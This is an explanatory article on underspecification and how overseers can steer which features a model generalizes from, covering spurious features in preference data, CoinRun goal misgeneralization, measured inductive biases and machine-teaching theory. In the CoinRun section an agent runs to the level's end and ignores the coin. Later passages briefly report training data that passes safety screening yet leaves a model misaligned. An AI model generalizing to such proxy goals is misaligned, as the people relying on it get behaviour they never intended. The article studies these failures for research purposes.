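# How overseers can signal which features a model should generalize from

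## Why a correct label leaves the relevant feature open

Machine-learning systems, including language models, learn much of their behavior from judgments. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters approved. A favorable rating shows that an answer was good but not why, and the model has to infer the reason somehow before it can handle a question nobody rated.

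The overseer is the person, team or AI system that supplies a model's training signal, which is anything the overseer gives the model to learn from, such as examples, labels, ratings, demonstrations, marks or explanations. A feature is a property of an input or output that a model could base its behavior on, such as the length of an answer or the color of an object. The intended feature is the one the overseer wants the model to generalize from. Generalization is what the model does on cases outside its training data. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in training but is not what makes it right.

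### An overseer who approves correct answers

Suppose an overseer approves every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. In the data, the correct answers all happen to be long and confident, and the wrong ones short and hesitant, perhaps because people who know a subject write more about it and hedge less. Correctness is the intended feature, while length and confidence are spurious.

Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of answer, and the training data contain two of those eight kinds. The right-hand columns show the results of applying four possible rules.

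| Correct | Long | Confident | Overseer's verdict in training | Approve if correct | Approve if long | Approve if confident | Approve if at least two hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | none | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| yes | no | yes | none | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | none | approve | reject | reject | reject |
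| no | yes | yes | none | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| no | yes | no | none | reject | approve | reject | reject |
| no | no | yes | none | reject | reject | approve | reject |
| no | no | no | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |

If a rule is any way of marking the eight rows "approve" or "reject", there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The training data determine the labels for the top and bottom rows and leave the other six open, so $2^6 = 64$ rules, including the one the overseer had in mind, reproduce all the overseer's verdicts. This is underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new cases. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures it with a similar count, the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions away from the training distribution.

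A disagreement case is one in which the intended and the spurious feature call for different behavior. Correctness conflicts with length in four rows of the table, and with confidence in four. The long, confident, false answer is probably the one to worry about in practice, because it passes three of the four rules shown.

Real preference data are partly ambiguous in this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some surface features were unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected answers in the Skywork dataset. Reward models (networks that score answers as a rater would) trained on that dataset often relied too heavily on such features. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separated length from correctness by using math answers, whose length can change without making them wrong. An older reward model favored longer answers, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalized length.

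The example's two spurious features, length and confidence, appear together in one experiment. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, but the same logic applies to the table, where an overseer who rules out "approve if long" still has to rule out "approve if confident".

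### Right labels, and plenty of them

Wrong labels are a different problem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways human judges introduce systematic error into a training signal, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Removing those errors is worthwhile, but it would not help in the example, where the overseer made none and 64 rules are still possible.

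Ten thousand more answers of the same two kinds would leave the same 64 rules. Developers usually check a trained model by testing it on a random part of the data that they held back, but that part also contains only the top and bottom rows, so all 64 rules get a perfect score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models with matching held-out scores performed differently on stress tests, which probe behavior that held-out evaluation misses. These differences matter because a flaw forced by the data should have appeared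 in every run.

Data can also force a model to rely on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the lesion might lack, so a model had to use the ink to get the best possible score on that data.

Something close to the ink case can happen in preference training with flawless labels. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyzed direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other. They assumed that a change in spurious features alone never changes a rater's preference. For a simplified model, and for small changes to its weights, training on unlimited data ends at the solution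 of

$$\Sigma\,\tilde{\theta} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu .$$

$\tilde{\theta}$ is the change in the weight the model gives each feature, $\mu$ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, $\Sigma$ measures how those differences vary together, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Length generally gets a nonzero weight if preferred answers are longer on average or if differences in length correlate with differences in quality. These two effects enter the solution with opposite signs, so they can cancel in special cases. The number of training pairs does not appear in the equation.

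The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports experiments that support this. One tested a neural network on data with the spurious correlations reversed, and its accuracy was about 25% after both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. In another, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details such as the street number tracked a hotel's true value almost perfectly. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data of the same kind, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reliance on spurious features with a different kind of data, pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in those features.

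### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from CoinRun, a video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. With enough levels and training, agents learned to play nearly perfectly on all of them.

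*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines what goal a game-playing agent learned to pursue. The agent was trained on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin against the wall at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. But an agent that runs to the end of the level collects the coin every time, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward throughout training.

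At test time the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from reward misspecification, in which bad behavior earns a high score because the designer wrote the reward badly. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent's behavior at test time earned a low score.

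Raw success rates can hide the fact that an agent isn't aiming for the coin, because some coins lie in its path and it picks them up in passing. A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, only slightly above the 55.5% baseline for an agent not aiming at the coin.

"Go right" was not the only wrong feature the agent could learn. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different features, a direction and a landmark, instead of the coin.

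Later work has mostly been about how much it takes to fix this. Langosco and colleagues themselves found that the agent did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. The 2023 replication also describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without reward information and came to pursue the coin.

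The 2% figure does not transfer, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of disagreement cases in three maze games. In a game where the cheese is usually in one corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until roughly 10% of levels had the cheese somewhere else. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share, and one with cheese and a dish needed only 1%. They explain this by noting that training never finds the exact optimum. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score (with scores between 0 and 1), and disagreement cases make up no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as near-optimal.

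Their remedy is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. For an agent that ignores the cheese, those are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. When these made up 1% of levels, every version of the method tested solved the corner game. In the keys-and-chests game, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The method also requires that training can reach cases where the features disagree, and that the reward is correct in those cases.

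### What decides when the data do not

When the training data fit "coin" and "right" equally well, which one an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda traces this bias to the design of the system and its training, such as the architecture, the optimizer, the order of the training material and the way the system splits text into tokens. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that bring reward more often along the way.

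The preference for simplicity has a mathematical form in at least one idealized setting. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a theory of Bayesian learning in which, after $n$ examples, a learner in effect ranks each solution $w$ by

$$n\,\ell(w) + \lambda(w)\log n ,$$

with lower values better. Here $\ell$ is the average error and $\lambda$ measures complexity. If an intended and a spurious rule have the same error, the first term cancels and the simpler rule wins, by a margin that grows with $n$. So more data of the same kind would make this learner more committed to the spurious rule, if that happens to be the simpler one. Once disagreement cases give the intended rule a lower error, the first term takes over as $n$ grows. Real networks learn by a different procedure and may not follow the formula closely.

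It is also hard to guess which features are simple for a given network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that color influenced it more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape had the stronger influence in maze agents of a broadly similar design. They also found that features that mattered in a first stage of training still had some influence after a second stage with a different goal, so a model's bias toward certain features depends partly on its training history.

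### What an overseer can add

An overseer who does not want inductive bias to determine which feature a model generalizes from has to supply more than a label. There are five main ways to do this, and the long, confident answers can illustrate each.

- The overseer can choose the examples, for instance by adding a correct answer that is short and hesitant and approving it. A set that leaves the learner with only the target rule is a teaching set.
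- The overseer can tag the data. An instruction to "answer at length and with confidence", attached to the training prompts and absent afterwards, gives the model another explanation for the style of the approved answers.
- The overseer can mark the evidence, say by highlighting the line of an answer that makes it correct.
- The overseer can state the reason in words: the figure is right, and the length played no part.
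- The overseer can signal that teaching is under way. Take two answers that are alike except for one fact, with only one of them approved. A learner that knows the overseer picked this pair on purpose can conclude that the fact matters and also that the overseer wanted it to notice, which it could not conclude from a pair drawn at random.

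## Finding the features that the training data leaves undecided

All five methods require the overseer to know which features are competing. For example, an overseer would only think to add a short, hesitant, correct answer to a dataset after noticing that the correct answers so far have been long and confident. So the overseer first has to list the features that accompany the right answer, then find out which of them the model would use by default.

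### Counting the cases that separate two features

In the earlier example, length and correctness always went together. Suppose instead that an overseer approves 1,000 correct answers, 960 long and 40 short, and rejects 1,000 wrong answers, all short. The rule "approve if long" fails only on the 40 short correct answers, so it matches the overseer on 98% of the dataset. A model that has learned to rely on length would therefore gain only two percentage points of accuracy by switching to correctness. The 40 are also easy to miss, since someone who reads 20 approved answers at random has about a 44% chance of seeing none of them.

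The direction of the disagreement matters too. The 40 cases show that a short answer can be good, but not that a long answer can be bad. The rule "approve if correct or long" fits all 2,000 verdicts and would approve every long, wrong answer. To exclude that rule, the overseer needs some rejected answers that are long and wrong, so it makes sense to count the two kinds of disagreement case separately.

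*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar count from a real dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Among training pairs in which the first sentence contained all the words of the second, 90% had the label "follows". The language model BERT, trained on this data, predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer followed the judge". It relied on the shared words even though other researchers could read who did what to whom from its internal representations with more than 90% accuracy. A count like this shows how few training examples contradict a wrong rule, but the overseer still has to test whether the model adopts that rule.

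### Measuring the default

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, do this with in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They gave a model 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, eight positive film reviews were labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three sets of examples.

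The score for a feature $h$ is the share of these disagreement cases in which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches it:

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = h(x)] .$$

The two features disagree in every case, so their scores add up to 100%, and 50% means no overall preference. Si and colleagues paired the usual label of four tasks with a range of rival features. They tested a base version of GPT-3 and one that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The last two columns give the average share of cases in which each model followed the usual label.

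| Task | Rival features | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | film or restaurant, length, final punctuation, the word "food" or "nice", capitals | 89% | 97% |
| Toxicity of a comment | gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, capitals | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | source of the text, shared words, length, negation | 32% | 66% |
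| Yes-or-no question about a passage | question word, shared words, comparison question, passage length | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment, and neither had a clear preference on toxicity. On the two tasks that involve comparing texts, the base model leaned toward the rival features and the instruction-tuned model toward the usual label. Length determined fewer than 2% of either model's answers when it competed with sentiment, but the base model followed it in 63% of the toxicity cases. The effect of length therefore depends on the model and the competing feature, so an overseer can't rely on a general rule about whether models prefer it.

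The researchers then tried to shift these preferences in four ways. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, added a stock explanation to each example, or changed half of the examples to disagreement cases. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Base model, toward usual label | Base model, toward rival | Tuned model, toward usual label | Tuned model, toward rival |
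|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +1.6 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +15.6 | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| Disagreement cases | +12.9 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +21.1 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +33.8 |

On average, instructions had almost no effect on the base model and a substantial effect on the tuned one, but results varied widely between features. An instruction to classify by topic raised the share of cases in which the tuned model used topic rather than sentiment from 7.6% to 98.9%. Final punctuation was much harder to teach. The model used it in 0.9% of cases at first, and in only 2% when half of the examples showed that punctuation, not sentiment, determined the label. The share was about 15% with an instruction and about 50% with explanations. Explanations had an extra advantage because the model also wrote one before answering each test case, so it had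 to name the punctuation mark first.

GPT-3 is far behind current models, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest, but an overseer can rerun the procedure on any model they can prompt. However, a default measured by prompting may not carry over to training. When prompted, GPT-3 nearly always chose sentiment over the presence of a single word, whereas *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that learned the opposite from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). Its 4,038 training examples came from restaurant reviews, filtered so that a review mentioned "ambiance" exactly when it was positive, and the model learned to predict positive sentiment whenever the word appeared. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that language models can pick up length biases from examples in a prompt,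 so the weak effect of length when it competed with sentiment doesn't show that models ignore length in general.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same design for fine-tuning in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one, the label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether "the" comes before "a". They fine-tuned 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa that had been pretrained on different amounts of text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Most versions could detect both kinds of feature when tested on each separately. But with fully ambiguous data, only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words relied on the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still often relied on the surface one.

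Small numbers of disagreement cases changed this. Models pretrained on a billion words generally switched to the grammatical feature when such cases made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched. In a task where the competing features were irregular past-tense verbs and title-case capitals, ten examples out of 10,000 were enough for the most heavily pretrained model. The 40 short answers in a thousand are a larger share than the models that switched needed, but they may still be too few, because these experiments used simple features in artificial sentences and their disagreement cases included each feature without the other.

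Overseers may be able to find the default without training the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The models' internal activations on the test prompts, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned their answers to those prompts would be afterwards.

### Why some features win

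Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two features, one that matched the label 90% of the time and another that was no more reliable but had a stronger signal in the input. When the two were equally reliable, networks relied more on the stronger signal than a statistically optimal classifier would. When that signal was amplified enough, they favored it even if it was less reliable. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

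The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The image network ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's color, even when that color was the less reliable guide. Salience here is the number of pixels an object covers. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this preference may explain why image classifiers often rely on the background instead of the smaller object in front of it.

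A feature's availability depends on more than its size. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a simple linear decoder could read color, shape and texture from the upper layers of an untrained image network. Color was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented color more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. In one network, shape was the less strongly represented feature and became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. In a separate experiment with strings of bits, an easy feature could suppress a harder one that predicted the label better.

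For language models, Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a model can extract a feature after pretraining. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and computed its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. A classifier that learns the feature quickly needs few bits. The comparison between the two features is a ratio,

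$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\text{MDL}(\text{intended})} ,$$

which is above 1 when the intended feature is the easier one to extract.

Lovering and colleagues compared this ratio with the amount of counterevidence each model needed, defined as the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the intended one. In a toy task, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network learned it perfectly with counterexamples in 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples. Across 20 pairs of features in English sentences, models tended to need less counterevidence when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and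 −0.67 for T5, another language model. Where the intended feature was easier to extract, models learned it without counterexamples. These are correlations, and the researchers did not change a feature's extractability to see whether the model's choice would follow.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern when a reward model provided the training signal instead of labels. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of it. GPT-2 stopped relying on that word when 5% of the training prompts had it without a high rating. An easier task needed only 1%, and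 one based on counting spaces needed 50%. If 40 in every thousand answers in the worked count were long and false, that 4% would be enough for the easiest of these tasks but far too little for the hardest.

Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts that had the intended feature without the spurious one, which never occurred in training. On these prompts, more counterexamples helped in the ratings task but not reliably in the others. A model taught that length is not sufficient may therefore still treat it as necessary. In the space-counting task, large amounts of counterevidence also lowered the reward on prompts that had both features. One explanation they offer is that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

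Many researchers summarize all this as a bias toward simple features, but they disagree on what "simple" means. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists definitions based on the shape of the decision boundary, how many parameters a model needs to learn the feature, how well a linear probe can read it before training, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. The bias can also develop during training. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) extracted 10,000 features from an image network and found that the network clearly relied on the simpler ones at the end of training, but not after the first pass through the data.

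Paren's own experiments compare two architectures on features whose difficulty and reliability are easy to set. Each feature is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits (whether their sum is odd or even), and larger subsets make the feature harder to find. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, handled unreliable features better than multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, but handled hard features worse. The comparison is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. In another test, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time and a sixth always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it depended on ten or more bits.

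From this work, an overseer can roughly predict that a spurious feature will be dangerous if the model can extract it more easily than the intended one and few training cases count against it. Correctness is probably hard to extract when a question is difficult, while answer length is always easy to extract. So even within a single dataset, length may be a much more serious worry on questions the model can barely answer than on easy ones.

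### Patterns that only show across a whole dataset

Some features are impossible to spot in a single example. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found this while fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations designed to instill good traits. To teach "appropriate agency", they generated examples in which the model asks for clarification when a question is underspecified. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

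Each of those examples was reasonable. But if every question in a dataset is unclear, "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" fit the data equally well, and the second rule is simpler. The team makes a similar point about its training documents, that with too much data of the form "if X then Y", a model can reduce its error by learning to do Y whether or not X holds.

In response, they built a procedure that looks for such patterns before training. It has three steps.

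1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of conversations and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviors that recur within each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The procedure merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. **Autorate.** Each remaining pattern becomes a question for an automated rater, which counts matches in a larger sample. It keeps separate counts for loose and unambiguous matches.

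The output is a list of candidate features with their frequencies. An overseer still has to decide which features are unwanted, since a common one may be what the data should teach. The frequency also doesn't show whether the model will learn a feature, or how closely that feature coincides with the behavior the overseer intended.

The team's filtering experiment shows why checking is worthwhile. A version of the model had done worse on a test in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to validate delusions. Using the procedure, the team found that many training responses opened by validating the user's emotions, which seemed a plausible cause. They removed these responses and retrained the model. They did the same for another pattern, in which the first sentence directly agrees with or refutes the user's premise. Each pattern appeared in more than 20% of the data.

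Emotionally validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of the retrained model's responses, and openings with a direct verdict fell from 52% to 41%. On the delusion scores, both filtered models did about as well as the model trained on all the synthetic data, and much better than a model trained on none of it. So the suspected cause was probably not the cause, at least in this setup. Filtering also left most of each habit in place. The filter may have missed some examples, or the habit may come partly from the rest of the model's training. Either way, deleting the examples that show a pattern is less effective than it sounds. The experiment also shows that a model can learn a pattern without any change in the score the overseer is monitoring.

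A similar search is possible with preference data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares ways to extract features that predict which answer an AI judge will choose. Some of the methods use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into parts, only a few of which are active at once. These methods found the most features that could be clearly described in words, and one found more than four times as many as a standard statistical method. Supervised methods predicted the judge's choices far better but found fewer of these features.

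### Features that nobody lists

An overseer cannot list a feature it does not notice. Si and colleagues chose their features by hand, and DeepMind's scan finds only patterns that a language model can detect and describe. The readable features in the preference study missed much of what predicted the judge's choices, so some of what drives those choices may have no obvious name.

An overseer could easily miss a feature like sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests whether language models learn to associate a prompt's syntax with its subject area, independently of the words. An overseer checking those prompts for accuracy would have no reason to look at their grammar. Finding one spurious feature can also hide another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in Waterbirds, a set of bird images with a known shortcut in the background.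 The measure detected a shortcut that the network learned early but could not detect one that it learned later, which arose because most of the birds were land birds.

Screening for harmful content does not solve this, because the content may be harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

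Knowing how the data was put together helps an overseer find these features. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces many spurious features to curation. The criterion used to select examples can bring in a side trait along with the intended skill, and the model can't tell the two apart from that dataset alone. An overseer who knows the criterion can ask what else it would have selected for. For example, if the approved answers all came from professional reviewers, they may share a tone, a typical length and a set of opinions. The overseer can add each of these to the list before noticing it in any answer.

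## The smallest set of examples that identifies the relevant features

An overseer who has listed the competing features can use teaching theory to work out the smallest number of examples needed to show which ones matter. In the usual first case, each item is a number between 0 and 1, and the rule approves all numbers at or above some cutoff.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways for a learner to find, to within 0.001, the cutoff between rejected and approved numbers. A learner that receives random labelled numbers needs about 1,000, because it can only place the cutoff between the highest rejected number and the lowest approved one, and that gap shrinks slowly. A learner that chooses which numbers to have labelled needs about 10, since each label halves the remaining interval. An overseer who already knows the cutoff can teach it with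 two examples, a rejected number just below it and an approved number just above. Greater precision requires more random examples or more queries, but the overseer can still use two examples, placed closer together.

### Version spaces and teaching sets

The version space is the set of rules that fit all the examples so far. In the table of long, confident answers, it consisted of the 64 rules that reproduced the overseer's verdicts. If $H$ is the set of rules the learner can consider, and $D$ is a set of examples, each an item $x$ with its label $y$, then

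$$VS(D) = \{h \in H : h(x) = y \text{ for every } (x,y) \in D\} .$$

A teaching set for a rule leaves only that rule in the version space. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the size of the smallest teaching set, taken for the rule that needs the most examples:

$$TD(H) = \max_{h \in H}\ \min\{|D| : VS(D) = \{h\}\} .$$

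*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible cutoffs. To teach a cutoff of 9, the overseer rejects 8 and approves 9. The cutoff that approves everything takes one example (approve 1), and so does the cutoff that approves nothing (reject 10). Every other cutoff takes two, so the teaching dimension of the class is 2.

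A teaching set has to work for every learner that outputs a rule consistent with the examples. Goldman and Kearns included this condition to prevent collusion. Without it, the overseer and the learner could number the rules and items in advance, and the overseer could then convey rule 12 by showing item 12, whatever its label.

### Rules that require several features

Many of the rules an overseer cares about require certain features and ignore the rest. Suppose each answer has 20 yes-or-no features, and the overseer approves the answers that are correct, relevant and polite. The other 17 features, including length and confidence, don't matter. A rule of this kind can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) possible rules, but five examples are enough to identify the right one.

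| Example | Correct, relevant, polite | Other 17 features | Verdict | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | all present | approve | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | yes, yes, yes | all absent | approve | 8 |
| 3 | no, yes, yes | all present | reject | 4 |
| 4 | yes, no, yes | all present | reject | 2 |
| 5 | yes, yes, no | all present | reject | 1 |

The first example is an approved answer with all 20 features, so it excludes every rule that forbids a feature. Each feature can now only be required or ignored, which leaves $2^{20}$ rules. The second approved answer has only the three relevant features. A rule that required any of the other 17 would have rejected it, so only the $2^3 = 8$ rules that ignore those 17 remain. Each rejected answer then lacks a different one of the three relevant features. A rule that ignored the missing feature would have approved the answer, so each rejection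 eliminates half of the remaining rules.

Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set will do. For a rule with $r$ relevant features out of $n$, the smallest teaching set has

$$\min(r+2,\ n+1)$$

examples. Two approved answers are necessary whenever some feature is irrelevant. With only one, the learner could adopt the rule that approves that exact kind of answer and nothing else, which fits any collection of rejected answers too.

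At least $r$ rejected answers are also necessary. Suppose $r-1$ were enough. For each rejected answer, we can pick one relevant feature on which it fails, then build a new rule that requires only the picked features. This rule rejects all the rejected answers and approves everything the intended rule approves, but it requires at most $r-1$ features. Since this different rule also fits the data, the examples do not identify the intended one. If all $n$ features are relevant, approved answers have no irrelevant features to vary, so the smallest set contains one approved answer and $n$ rejected ones, for a total of $n+1$.

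With 20 features, the hardest rules need 21 examples, so the teaching dimension of the class, in the strict sense, is 21. For a particular rule, though, the number of examples depends on how many features are relevant, not on the total number of features. A rule with three relevant features out of 20,000 still needs five examples. If the learner knows that rules never forbid a feature, the formula becomes $\min(r+1,\ n)$. A single approved answer that has only the three relevant features then replaces the first two examples, which reduces the total to four.

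Each irrelevant feature only needs to be present in some approved answers and absent from others, so an overseer who cannot write a second answer that varies all 17 features can spread the differences over several answers.

In the original example, correctness was the only relevant feature out of three, so three answers are enough. The overseer approves one that is correct, long and confident, approves one that is correct, short and hesitant, and rejects one that is wrong, long and confident. The second and third answers are disagreement cases of opposite kinds. The size of a teaching set also depends on which rules the learner considers. Three answers are enough here because the learner considers only the 27 rules that require, forbid or ignore each feature. If it considered all 256 ways of labelling the eight combinations of features, those three answers would leave 32 possible rules, and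 the overseer would have to label all eight combinations to identify the right one.

### The same job with random examples

With random data, a spurious feature remains a candidate until the data includes an approved answer without it. If 95% of the answers that deserve approval are long, the chance that $k$ random ones are all long is $0.95^k$, which first falls below 5% at $k = 59$. An overseer who knows that length is spurious can rule it out with one well-chosen pair of answers.

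The overseer needs more approved answers when there are many spurious features. If each of the 17 irrelevant features is present in 95% of approved answers, and they vary independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them appears in all of the first 59. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 114 approved answers. For a single feature present in 99% of approved answers, reaching the same threshold would take 299. If a feature is present in every approved answer, no number of them would rule it out.

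*Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) makes a similar comparison for six features. Under a standard bound, 96 random examples are enough for a 95% chance of learning a rule with at most 10% error, while seven chosen examples teach any rule of this kind exactly. For 20 features, the bound rises to 250 random examples. These are theoretical best cases for the overseer, and untrained people do not naturally choose such efficient sets.

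### Rules that are hard to teach

Some simple-looking classes of rules need enormous teaching sets. Suppose a class has one rule for each kind of answer, which approves only that kind, plus one rule that approves nothing. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of answer. The overseer can teach any rule that approves one kind by showing a single approved answer. But to teach "approve nothing", the overseer has to show a rejected answer of every kind, because each rejection excludes only one other rule.

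Goldman and Kearns show that removing the "approve nothing" rule brings the teaching dimension of this class down to 1. They also compare the teaching dimension with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs to get most cases right, and for this class it is 1. A rule that wrongly approves one kind of answer in a million is nearly always right on random data, so a learner needs few examples to learn "approve nothing" approximately. It needs many examples to exclude every rare exception, which an overseer would want to do if the exception were a dangerous action.

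The number of examples needed also depends on whether the learner considers how the overseer chose them. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) gives an upper limit on this number, equal to the VC dimension, for one model of teaching in which the learner can use that information.

Even where a small teaching set exists, finding it can be hard. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one is equivalent to set cover, the task of covering a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the rival rules, and each example covers the rivals it excludes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, repeatedly choosing the example that excludes the most remaining rivals produces a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. An overseer with a written list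 of rival rules and a pool of candidate answers could do this by computer.

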